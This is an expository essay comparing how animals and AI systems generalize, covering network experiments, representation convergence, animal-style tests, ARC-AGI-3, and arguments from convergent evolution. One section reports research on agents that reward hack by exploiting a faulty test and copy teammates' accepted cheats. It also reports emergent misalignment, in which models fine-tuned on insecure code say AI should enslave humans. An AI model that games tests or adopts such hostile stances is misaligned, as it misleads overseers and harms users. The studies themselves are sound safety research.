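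Rich networks learned features that fit this solution, while lazy ones could not. Tong and Pehlevan estimate a rich network's accuracy on pairs of new items after training on *n* different items (three or more):

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½Φ(√(2(*n*² − *n*) / (13(π − 2))))

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The formula gives 91% for three training items, 97% for five and over 99% for eight. Monkeys and pigeons still performed at chance after training on eight pictures. The comparison favors the network, because it received each item as a clean list of numbers and did not have to pick it out from a scene.

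Lazy networks could also succeed, but they needed many more training items. In the worst case, the number needed rises with the square of the number of values that describe each item. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that pigeons may resemble lazy networks and humans may resemble rich ones, but they admit that nobody knows quite how to measure richness in a living brain. If they are right, crows might learn the rule faster than pigeons because training changes crows' neural responses more, rather than because crows have a special circuit.

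In three tests with images, rich networks generally learned from fewer examples. But on photographs of everyday objects, where "same" meant "in the same category", the richest network did worst, possibly because it had memorized its training pictures. An animal that adapts its features strongly to each task could face the same risk when it has few examples.

### Earlier experience and choice of training pictures

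Previous training also changes the result. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer. When both were trained from scratch on pairs of random closed curves, called squiggles, neither beat chance on new squiggles. Versions of both that had already learned to match photographs with their captions, a procedure known as CLIP, did well on new squiggles. The researchers then tested these versions on quite different items.

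The table shows the average accuracy on the three types of item that were not in a network's same/different training. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Items in same/different training | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 88.9% | 82.0% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| Photographs of objects | 67.6% | 72.6% |

When trained on the same items, the ResNet and the transformer differed by 5 to 14 points, and which one did better depended on the items. Changing the training items made a difference of up to 21 points for the ResNet and 29 for the transformer, so the training items mattered more than the choice between these two designs.

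Squiggles may have trained the transformer so well because they had no colour or texture it could use as a shortcut. A transformer trained on photographs scored exactly 50% on squiggles, probably because it had learned to compare colour and texture rather than shape. Pigeons may rely on a similar shortcut when they sort large arrays of pictures. Even with squiggle training, one of five runs with different random starting points transferred much less well than the others.

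The networks had been trained on photographs and captions before the same/different training began, which also makes it harder to say what was new to them. The photographs in the final test resembled pictures from that earlier training. A similar question arises about the grey parrot Alex, who had spent years learning English labels before he compared objects.

Networks can also match one relation to another, as hooded crows and amazon parrots did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which networks with ordinary training generalized on such a task, as long as their inputs represented each item as a pattern across many units. So passing these tests does not require an architecture designed specifically for relations. The 2018 failures were limited to particular networks with particular training.

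### Whether different networks form the same representations

Two networks could give the same answers while representing the world very differently inside. To check, researchers can compare which items each network treats as similar. One measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, works as follows:

1. Give both networks the same set of items and record the pattern of activity that each item produces.
2. For each item, find the *k* other items with the most similar patterns in the first network, then do the same in the second.
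3. Calculate what share of these neighbours the two lists have in common, and average this share over all items.

If a crow's three nearest neighbours are a raven, a magpie and a jackdaw in one network, and a raven, a magpie and a pigeon in the other, the overlap for the crow is 2/3. With 1,001 items and 10 neighbours per item, two unrelated networks would have an average overlap of about 1% by chance. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model a set of pictures and the language model their captions.

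*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures differ and some learn from pictures and others from text. If true, this supports the view that many structures can arrive at the same solution. In 2026, researchers disputed both the measurements and what they mean.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores even without real convergence. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the items so that any remaining similarity must be accidental. After the correction, much of the convergence on measures of overall similarity disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between them no longer matched.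 Two networks might both place the raven closest to the crow, but at different distances.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports another example of the same problem. Measured by CKA, language models with random parameters had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Untrained networks can't have converged on a model of reality, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture. This result doesn't refute the agreement about neighbours, though, because CKA is one of the overall measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap.

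Defenders of the hypothesis replied in the autumn. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer, more capable language models continue to become more similar to vision models if the captions are clear and informative. But a vision model and a language model are still far less similar to each other than two vision models or two language models are.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) suggests that the goal of training matters more than size. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained to predict representations instead of the next token, scored 0.184 for similarity to vision models, while a language model about 660 times larger scored 0.154. The text model's data may explain part of its advantage, because it had also trained on text that accompanied pictures on the web. An even smaller model of the same kind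 scored 0.034 when trained on a standard set of captions and 0.125 when trained on text from 50 million web images.

Even if two networks organize items similarly, one may not be able to use the other's representations. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) joined a vision model to a language model through an adapter, a small network that translates between them. Each model could recognize a concept such as "zebra" on its own, but the combined model failed on it if the adapter had never trained on zebras. If the two representations had matched closely enough, an adapter trained on other animals should have been able to translate zebras too. Testing the adapter on concepts missing from its training is stricter than computing a similarity score because it measures generalization directly.

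*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the philosophical objection that similarity statistics can't settle what a network represents. A pattern that appears whenever there is a zebra might stand for zebras or for anything striped and horse-shaped, and two networks could match closely whichever it stands for. Testing them on a striped horse would be more informative than another measurement on ordinary pictures.

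### Artificial networks and brains

Researchers have also compared networks with brains to test whether similar architectures produce similar representations. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or independent ways in which activity varies, from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that the networks shared were also the ones that best matched human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This suggests that the similarity comes mostly from what the networks share despite their different designs.

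Training data clearly affects this similarity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites earlier work that found a large effect. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied model size, amount of training and type of image in a family of vision transformers, and found that all three affected the similarity. The models came to resemble early sensory areas first, and prefrontal areas only after much more training.

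Architecture seems to matter most when a network has had little or no training. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that convolutional networks resembled the primate visual system well even before training. Transformers needed more data to catch up, but the differences shrank as the datasets grew. Similarly, an inherited brain plan might let an animal learn to solve some problems with less experience.

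The resemblance to brains is incomplete, however. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans and found that none fully captured how higher visual areas represent objects. The results were similar regardless of the networks' architecture or training, with or without recurrent connections. The networks may therefore converge because they share something that brains lack.

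These networks all learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces error. Many also learn from the same collections of text and photographs. Even a vision model and a language model learn from related data, because people tend to photograph and write about the same things. Crows and octopuses have much less experience in common, and nobody has shown that they share a learning rule as specific as gradient descent.

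Agreement among artificial networks is therefore weaker evidence of general principles than the number of models might suggest. Miller and colleagues' 3,000 models are not 3,000 independent cases, just as ten species of crow are not ten separate origins of intelligence. The networks are more useful for isolating causes, since researchers can change one factor at a time. Evidence comparable to that from crows and octopuses would require networks that generalize in the same way despite differing in architecture, data and learning rule.

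## How current AI systems generalize, including on tests built for animals

Researchers can rebuild an animal experiment in software and give an AI system much the same problem that a crow or an ape faced. The system then has to act, as the animal did, and not just label pictures or predict text.

### A simulated laboratory

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a virtual laboratory with several thousand ready-made versions of experiments from animal research. In these tests, as explained in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024), a ball-shaped agent moves around a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It earns rewards by touching green and yellow balls and loses them by touching red ones. Its score also drops steadily with time, so agents that wander score lower.

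Walls, tunnels, ramps and movable blocks turn the arena into different tests. The standard set has 900 tasks in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. At level 1 the agent only has to reach the food. At level 3 it must find a way around or over obstacles, at level 8 it must keep track of food that has gone out of sight, and at level 10 it must use objects as tools.

The designers first used these tasks in a 2019 competition with more than 60 entrants. The leading agents had learned through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. They had trained in the arena but had never seen the test tasks, so the competition tested whether their learning transferred to new tasks.

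In a later study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 played 40 of the tasks, four from each level. Mecattaf and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to three language models from mid-2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands, such as "turn 45 degrees" or "go forward 10 steps".

The children did best overall. The models completed some tasks at levels 1 and 2 and had occasional successes at levels 5, 6 and 8, but they did not outscore the ten best competition agents at any level. In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models a worked example of a simple task before retesting them on the first three levels. The example made no notable difference overall. These models are more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do in late 2026.

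### Why equal scores can mislead

At levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, the language models and the competition agents did about equally badly, but perhaps for different reasons. A competition agent could choose a new movement at every moment, while a language model received one image, sent a set of commands, and got no new image until it had finished moving. It could send at most 30 sets of commands per task. If it turned to face the opposite direction, it could miss a ball at its side. The language models also often lined up almost correctly with a ball and then went past it.

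A model might therefore fail a test of memory for hidden food because it steers badly. Unfamiliarity with transparent tubes may have caused similar failures in the cylinder task.

Each model also had only 12 trials per level, with three attempts at each of four tasks. A model with a 20% chance of success on every trial would fail all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The true uncertainty is larger, because the three attempts at each task are not independent. So two systems with very low scores may still differ in ability.

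High scores would be ambiguous too. An agent could find a hidden ball by remembering where it went or by searching the whole arena, and only its route would show which it had done. A language model might also have read about the original animal experiment. Mecattaf and colleagues think this is less of a problem in a simulated arena than in a written quiz, because the wording of a question can give away what the test is about.

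The format of the test can change the score as well. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) converts nine laboratory tests for rodents into small maps made of text characters and lists approximate rodent scores for comparison. The open-weight model that Bugaud examined most closely did worse when it was given a longer record of earlier steps or when it reasoned step by step. Pictures helped more than text for some model sizes but not others. A rat in a real maze has smells, whiskers and a body to guide it, so a model with the same score would have done a rather different task.

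Researchers could get better evidence about mechanism by using the methods they use with animals, changing one feature of the task at a time and checking whether the two systems make the same mistakes. The crow and monkey recordings were informative partly because both species' memories failed in a similar way.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out new rules from little experience. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the first two versions were passive, while the third is interactive. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

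ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 with 135 games, some public and some private. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a 2026 blog post, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, while people could solve every game.

That gap has closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of up to 99.9% on the semi-private games. The result depended heavily on the harness, the program that connects a model to a task and controls what the model keeps from one step to the next. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The other harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

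| Reasoning effort | Score with standard harness | Score with OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model, Astra, but with its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored almost perfectly even at the lowest settings. A researcher who had used only the standard harness at low effort might have concluded that Astra was bad at learning new games. Similarly, octopuses seemed almost unable to learn left from right until researchers began signalling their errors.

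It is debatable whether a harness is part of a system's architecture. It lies outside the network, but it serves some of the functions of working memory in an animal's brain. If we count it, this part of the architecture mattered a great deal, although it changed what the system could remember rather than how the network was wired.

The test also measures how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize first tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's tools and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who failed to finish, which probably makes people look more efficient.

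Counting actions helps rule out blind searching, which remained a possible explanation for the octopuses' success with the L-shaped box. Astra took few actions, which suggests it worked out how the games behaved and then planned.

Astra's notes support this. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and its own plans. In a separate set-up that let it write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. These programs formed part of a world model that researchers could read directly instead of inferring it from Astra's choices with Richens and colleagues' method. The human participants had no programming tools, so their results are not comparable with Astra's in this set-up.

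ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra can learn everything a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Anyone could practise on the public games, so it is also hard to know how far the test games differed from Astra's training. The scores are strong evidence that Astra can learn new games of this type quickly, but weaker evidence that it can generalize robustly to problems with vague goals or unreliable feedback.

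The rise from below 1% also shows that it is risky to infer a permanent limit from a failed test. We can't tell from the earlier scores whether the obstacle was the models' architecture, their training or the harness. In 2018, convolutional networks seemed unable to learn the same/different rule, but a different training method later solved most of the problem.

### Uneven skills at work

AI agents at work show a much less uniform level of skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents handle tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often the agents succeeded without human help:

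| Type of task | Estimated success | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46%, up from 23% | October, compared with March |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35%, up from 13% | October, compared with March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | 1 August to 18 October |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% | 1 August to 18 October |

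A gap of this size matters when a project needs both skills. If an agent had to monitor a training run and then write the code to serve the model, it would complete both about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25), assuming the two outcomes are independent. Even perfect monitoring would raise that to only 25%.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. They may have learned what agents do well and chosen more suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. They might also have come to trust the agents and given them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

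The figures also measure only whether an agent finished a task that a person had chosen. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers still criticized the agents' research judgement. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

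Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers "No", based on early evidence from a new test.

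One plausible explanation is that when a task is checkable, developers can automatically reward correct answers during training, and an agent can test its own work and try again. But this can't easily explain OpenAI's figures, because serving code seems at least as easy to check as a judgement about whether a training run is in trouble. Engineers can run the code and measure its speed. Familiarity, the amount of code involved and the consequences of a small error may matter too.

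Animals also do better on some kinds of tasks than others. The ravens, for example, had weak spatial scores on the ape test battery. An average across tasks can hide such differences in any learner, so it is a poor predictor of performance on an unfamiliar task.

The causes probably differ, though. A bird's strengths and weaknesses partly reflect its body, senses and the problems its ancestors faced, while an agent's depend on its training data, its rewards and the tools it can use. People can often guess what another person will find difficult because they have similar bodies and much of the same experience. They have less reason to trust such guesses about an octopus, and perhaps less still about an AI agent. An agent that can write a working program in minutes may fail at a task its user considers easier.

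### When bad habits carry over

Unwanted behaviour can generalize too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents that reward hack on programming problems, which means they get a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each problem came with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The agents were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

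Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then had agents solve two different problems in a row, the second with an empty record, to test whether the habit would carry over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first with an empty record. A cheat has to produce the particular wrong answer that a test expects, so the agents could not reuse the code they had seen and had to apply the same approach to new material.

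The habit did not last long. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so whatever the agents had picked up was in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem even though the record marked nothing as accepted, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Both problems were also of the same kind, with one faulty test each, so the agents generalized, but not robustly.

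Vaid also varied the label on the cheat to find out why agents copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The drop suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission, while the remaining copying suggests that they also learned a method from the cheat. A similar comparison between observers that saw an attack rewarded with food and observers that saw it go unrewarded would have helped test for stimulus enhancement in the 1992 octopus experiment.

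OpenAI's models and two small open models all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Training may explain the difference, though Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Changes to a network's parameters can spread behaviour much further. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave the finished GPT-4o model extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

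Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change.

A difference in inductive bias could account for this. The original examples fit both a narrow pattern, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests", and the model partly adopted the broad one. In the version with the security class, the assistant was doing what the user wanted, so the broad pattern no longer fit. The driver who had met red lights only at crossroads faced the same kind of ambiguity, although in her case the broader rule was the right one.

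Betley and colleagues found the effect in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. All the affected models still gave normal answers sometimes. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine. They found broad misbehaviour in all three families, even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

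The effect is therefore not limited to one company's model. But all three families are transformers trained on large and probably overlapping text collections, so they are far from independent. Repeating the experiment with a recurrent network trained on the same text would show whether the tendency to adopt the broad pattern depends on the transformer design.

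## Arguments from convergent evolution to forecasts about AI

As early as the 1970s, some researchers cited octopuses and crows to argue that intelligent machines were within reach. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that intelligence had evolved independently in vertebrates and molluscs, and again in birds. He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) added the general principle that if a thing evolved, designing something equally good can't be impossibly difficult.

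Moravec thought the main obstacle was that the computers of the time were about a million times too slow. *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expresses doubt that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. Each view was partly right, since later systems needed both much faster machines and new methods such as the transformer.

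Some of Moravec's animal evidence was weak. For octopuses, he relied partly on a film in which an octopus pulls the cork out of a fishbowl to reach a lobster. He also expected a bee's million neurons to produce only stereotyped behaviour, but honeybees have since transferred a rule from smells to colours. The analogy with flight is also limited, because aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Even if we know that a machine can match an animal's ability, we can infer little about how the machine will work.

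### Why our own success tells us little

Suppose a journalist interviews only lottery winners. All of them had winning tickets, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million, so the journalist can't learn the odds from these interviews. To estimate the odds, the journalist would have to ask about other people's tickets.

Arguments from human evolution are subject to an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation also determine what the observer sees. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that even if human-level intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to wonder about the odds would live on a planet where it did.

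The selection effect doesn't hide how hard it is to evolve traits that people could exist without. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives sonar as an example, in contrast to intelligence. If sonar evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth favours the 100% figure by 100 to 1. People could also exist without octopus intelligence. So when we estimate how easily intelligence evolves, only its origins outside our own line count as evidence.

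This reasoning relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers of some relevant kind. A rival approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, which says our existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers. Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

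With self-sampling alone, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. If we add self-indication, your existence had already made tails 100 times as likely as heads, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. But it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence. It also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to look to other lineages for evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

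### How much two successes prove

Suppose ten lineages besides our own could have evolved flexible intelligence, and two did, one leading to crows and parrots and one to octopuses. If each lineage independently had the same chance *p*, the probability of exactly two successes is 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸, because there are 45 ways to choose two lineages out of ten. If we exclude the birds because they inherited too much from an ancestor they share with us, one lineage out of nine succeeded, which has probability 9*p*(1 − *p*)⁸.

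| Chance of success for each lineage | Probability of two successes in ten | Probability of one success in nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.39% | 1.76% |
| 0.1 | 19.4% | 38.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.415% | 8.30% |

The evidence favours a chance of 0.5 over 0.01 by about 10.6 to 1 if we include the birds, but favours 0.01 over 0.5 by about 4.7 to 1 if we leave them out. Which of the two fits better therefore depends on whether we count the birds as an independent case. A chance of 0.1 fits better than either, with or without the birds.

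The evidence is more useful for ruling out extreme difficulty. If each lineage had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving flexible intelligence, exactly one success in nine lineages would be about 43,000 times less likely than if the chance were one in ten. But with birds excluded, the octopus is the only success, so this conclusion depends entirely on it. If further tests showed that octopuses are not flexible enough to count, there would be no successes in nine, and a chance of one in a million would fit the evidence better than one in ten.

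Crows and apes seem to be partly independent cases, so dropping the birds altogether probably goes too far. Crows are good evidence about what can evolve from an animal that already has a pallium, while octopuses are evidence about a longer path, from an ancestor with a much simpler nervous system.

It is also unclear which lineages had a realistic chance of evolving flexible intelligence. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who counted more than 28 animal phyla (the broadest groups of animals) and found intelligence only in our own and, doubtfully, in the cephalopods. Counting the cephalopods as one success among 27 other phyla would suggest a chance of about 4%. But many animals spend their adult lives fixed in one place, where flexible intelligence would be of little use, and a single phylum can contain many separate opportunities for it to evolve.

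Lineweaver also argues that these lineages are less independent than they look. Animals that evolved eyes independently had been separate lineages for only about 500 million of life's 4 billion years, or roughly 12% of their history. For the rest, they were a single lineage, evolving the same genes and biochemistry. The same applies to octopuses and crows, which both inherited neurons from a common ancestor.

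He then warns against treating the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence of a general evolutionary trend. A plot of nose length in elephants' ancestors would show a similar trend, because any species' most extreme feature must have become extreme at some point. This is a good argument against expecting evolution to head towards intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence is hard to build deliberately.

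Lineweaver and Moravec also mean different things by intelligence. Lineweaver means the ability to build a radio telescope, which only humans have shown, so he can accept that crows and octopuses are flexible and still deny that human-like intelligence is convergent. Shulman lists three possibilities that would fit the animal evidence:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from simple nervous systems.
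- Octopuses and crows evolve fairly easily, but the remaining step to human-level intelligence is hard.
- The common ancestor had an unusually extensible nervous system, and we see it only because observers could not have evolved without it.

Shulman and Bostrom compare the second possibility to chess programs, which beat people but could not easily be adapted to other tasks. The absence of other human-level species isn't conclusive, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so.

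### Clues from timing

The date humans appeared also provides some evidence. Suppose human-level intelligence required *n* hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. Among planets where intelligence evolved, the share on which it appeared at least that early would be 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty.

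If the hard-steps model is right, there were probably not dozens of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. But Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps at all. They propose that humans appeared late because Earth's surface first had to become habitable for complex life. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but if they are right, much of the delay had nothing to do with the difficulty of designing a mind and would not apply to engineers building AI.

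Another proposal was to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. They expected a more efficient search to need much less computation but could not say how much less.

AI developers trained networks on text written by people, so the networks could learn from the products of human intelligence without repeating its evolution. AI agents can now do research tasks that would take a person several hours, which largely settles whether machines can be highly capable. This doesn't show how hard it was for apes to become human. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask what else convergent evolution can predict about these systems.

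### Whether AI falls inside the basin

Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both hunt fish at speed, and water resists some shapes more than others. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) uses this example to divide convergence into three parts. The *selection pressures* are the physics of moving through water and the need for speed and efficiency. The *attractor* is the body shape that these pressures favour. The *basin* is the range of starting points and circumstances from which the pressures lead to that shape. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and never evolved a shark's shape.

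A prediction about AI based on intelligent animals therefore needs an account of the pressure that made them intelligent and a reason to think that AI systems face it too. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that primates, corvids, whales, dolphins and elephants are all social. One hypothesis is that these animals became intelligent by competing to understand one another. Extra intelligence may bring little further benefit if the environment gets no more complex, but rivals can keep getting smarter.

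If competition with other minds is the main pressure that produces flexible intelligence, agents that train against each other might develop it, while a model that trains alone on a fixed collection of text might not. Octopuses fit this hypothesis poorly because most live alone, and habitat explains cephalopod brain size better than social life does. If octopuses are flexibly intelligent, such competition is probably not the only way that flexible intelligence can evolve.

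*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) proposes a broader pressure, the need to predict a changing world with limited resources. It argues that the evidence from biology and AI is mutually supporting, because similar representations would not keep appearing in both if they were only a biological accident or only a product of engineering.

This would be a strong argument if engineers had worked without knowing about brains. But as *Evolution of Brains and Computers* explains, early artificial neurons imitated real ones, and vision networks borrowed the brain's step-by-step processing from edges to shapes. A better example of convergence may be Rent's rule, which describes the wiring of both brains and computer chips:

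*C* = *kN*ᵖ

*N* is the number of elements in one part of the system, *C* is the number of connections between that part and the rest, *k* is the average number of connections per element, and *p* is between 0 and 1. If *p* is 0.5, a part with four times as many elements needs only twice as many outside connections. Brains and chips both have to fit a lot of wiring into a small space, so they could share this pattern without one being copied from the other. But the rule concerns efficient wiring and doesn't predict how well a system generalizes.

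### Whether AI architectures converge

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) tests the comparison with evolution more directly. Spiro identified 14 features of AI architectures that were each invented three to five times by different research groups, including attention and gating, which controls how much of a signal passes through a network. Attention still had four origins when Spiro counted only inventions that came from different fields of application and shared no authors.

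These origins are much less independent than those of crows and octopuses, because someone who works on images can read a paper about translation. Spiro acknowledges this and treats the counts as upper limits. A useful comparison would need groups that demonstrably had no access to each other's ideas, which is hard to arrange in a field that publishes so quickly.

Spiro also collected 935 experiments in which researchers removed or changed part of a network. When they removed a whole component, performance got worse 68% of the time and better 13% of the time. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1 to 6% of mutations are beneficial, but the distributions of harmful and helpful effects had similar shapes for networks and organisms. Spiro concludes that the structure of the possible designs matters more than whether evolution or an engineer searches through them.

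This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. For most organisms, Spiro had to generate artificial data from published summaries. Ordinary software shows a similar pattern when researchers alter its code, so the resemblance may just mean that removing part of a working system usually harms it. The share of beneficial changes also depended on how Spiro collected the data. None of the 140 experiments collected by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that an AI model extracted from papers.

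### Differences that limit the analogy

AI systems differ from animals in several ways that could affect how they generalize:

| Difference | Animals | Most current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Senses and limbs shape what an animal can learn | Developers can add new tools or inputs |
| Survival | Evolution favours whatever helps genes spread | Developers favour good scores and useful behaviour |
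| Lifetime learning | Experience keeps changing the brain | Parameters usually stay fixed after training, and later experience enters as text or notes |
| Data | Mostly the animal's own experience | Huge collections of human writing and pictures |
| Learning rule | Synapses change, partly in response to chemical feedback | Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce error |

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes that people specify AI architectures and choose the training data, so the pressures on AI differ from those of evolution. Developers can therefore select for intelligence much more directly than evolution does. In nature, a cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and in a dangerous environment it may not live long enough to use what it learns.

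Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that intelligence may not help a species last. Horseshoe crabs have survived without it for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The comparison is uneven because it sets a group of species against a single one. But Klotz is right that intelligent beings are likely to overrate intelligence. Whether natural selection favours intelligence matters less for AI, because developers pay for it anyway.

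The difference in data may matter most for generalization. An AI system can learn from the written experience of millions of people, while a crow has no such record of other crows' experience. Competing AI systems can learn from the same writing, so even very different systems could end up with the same knowledge and the same mistakes.

### Many designs, similar failures

Convergent evolution might lead someone to predict that capable AI systems can have many designs, that they will fail in similar ways, or that they will have similar goals. The evidence is much stronger for some of these predictions than for others.

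The prediction that different designs can reach similar abilities has the best support. Crows and apes solve many of the same problems with differently arranged brains, and convolutional networks and vision transformers can reach nearly the same accuracy on photographs. The AI Impacts survey of birds and monkeys also weakly supports the prediction. Not every design will work, though, as the limits of fixed-size memories show.

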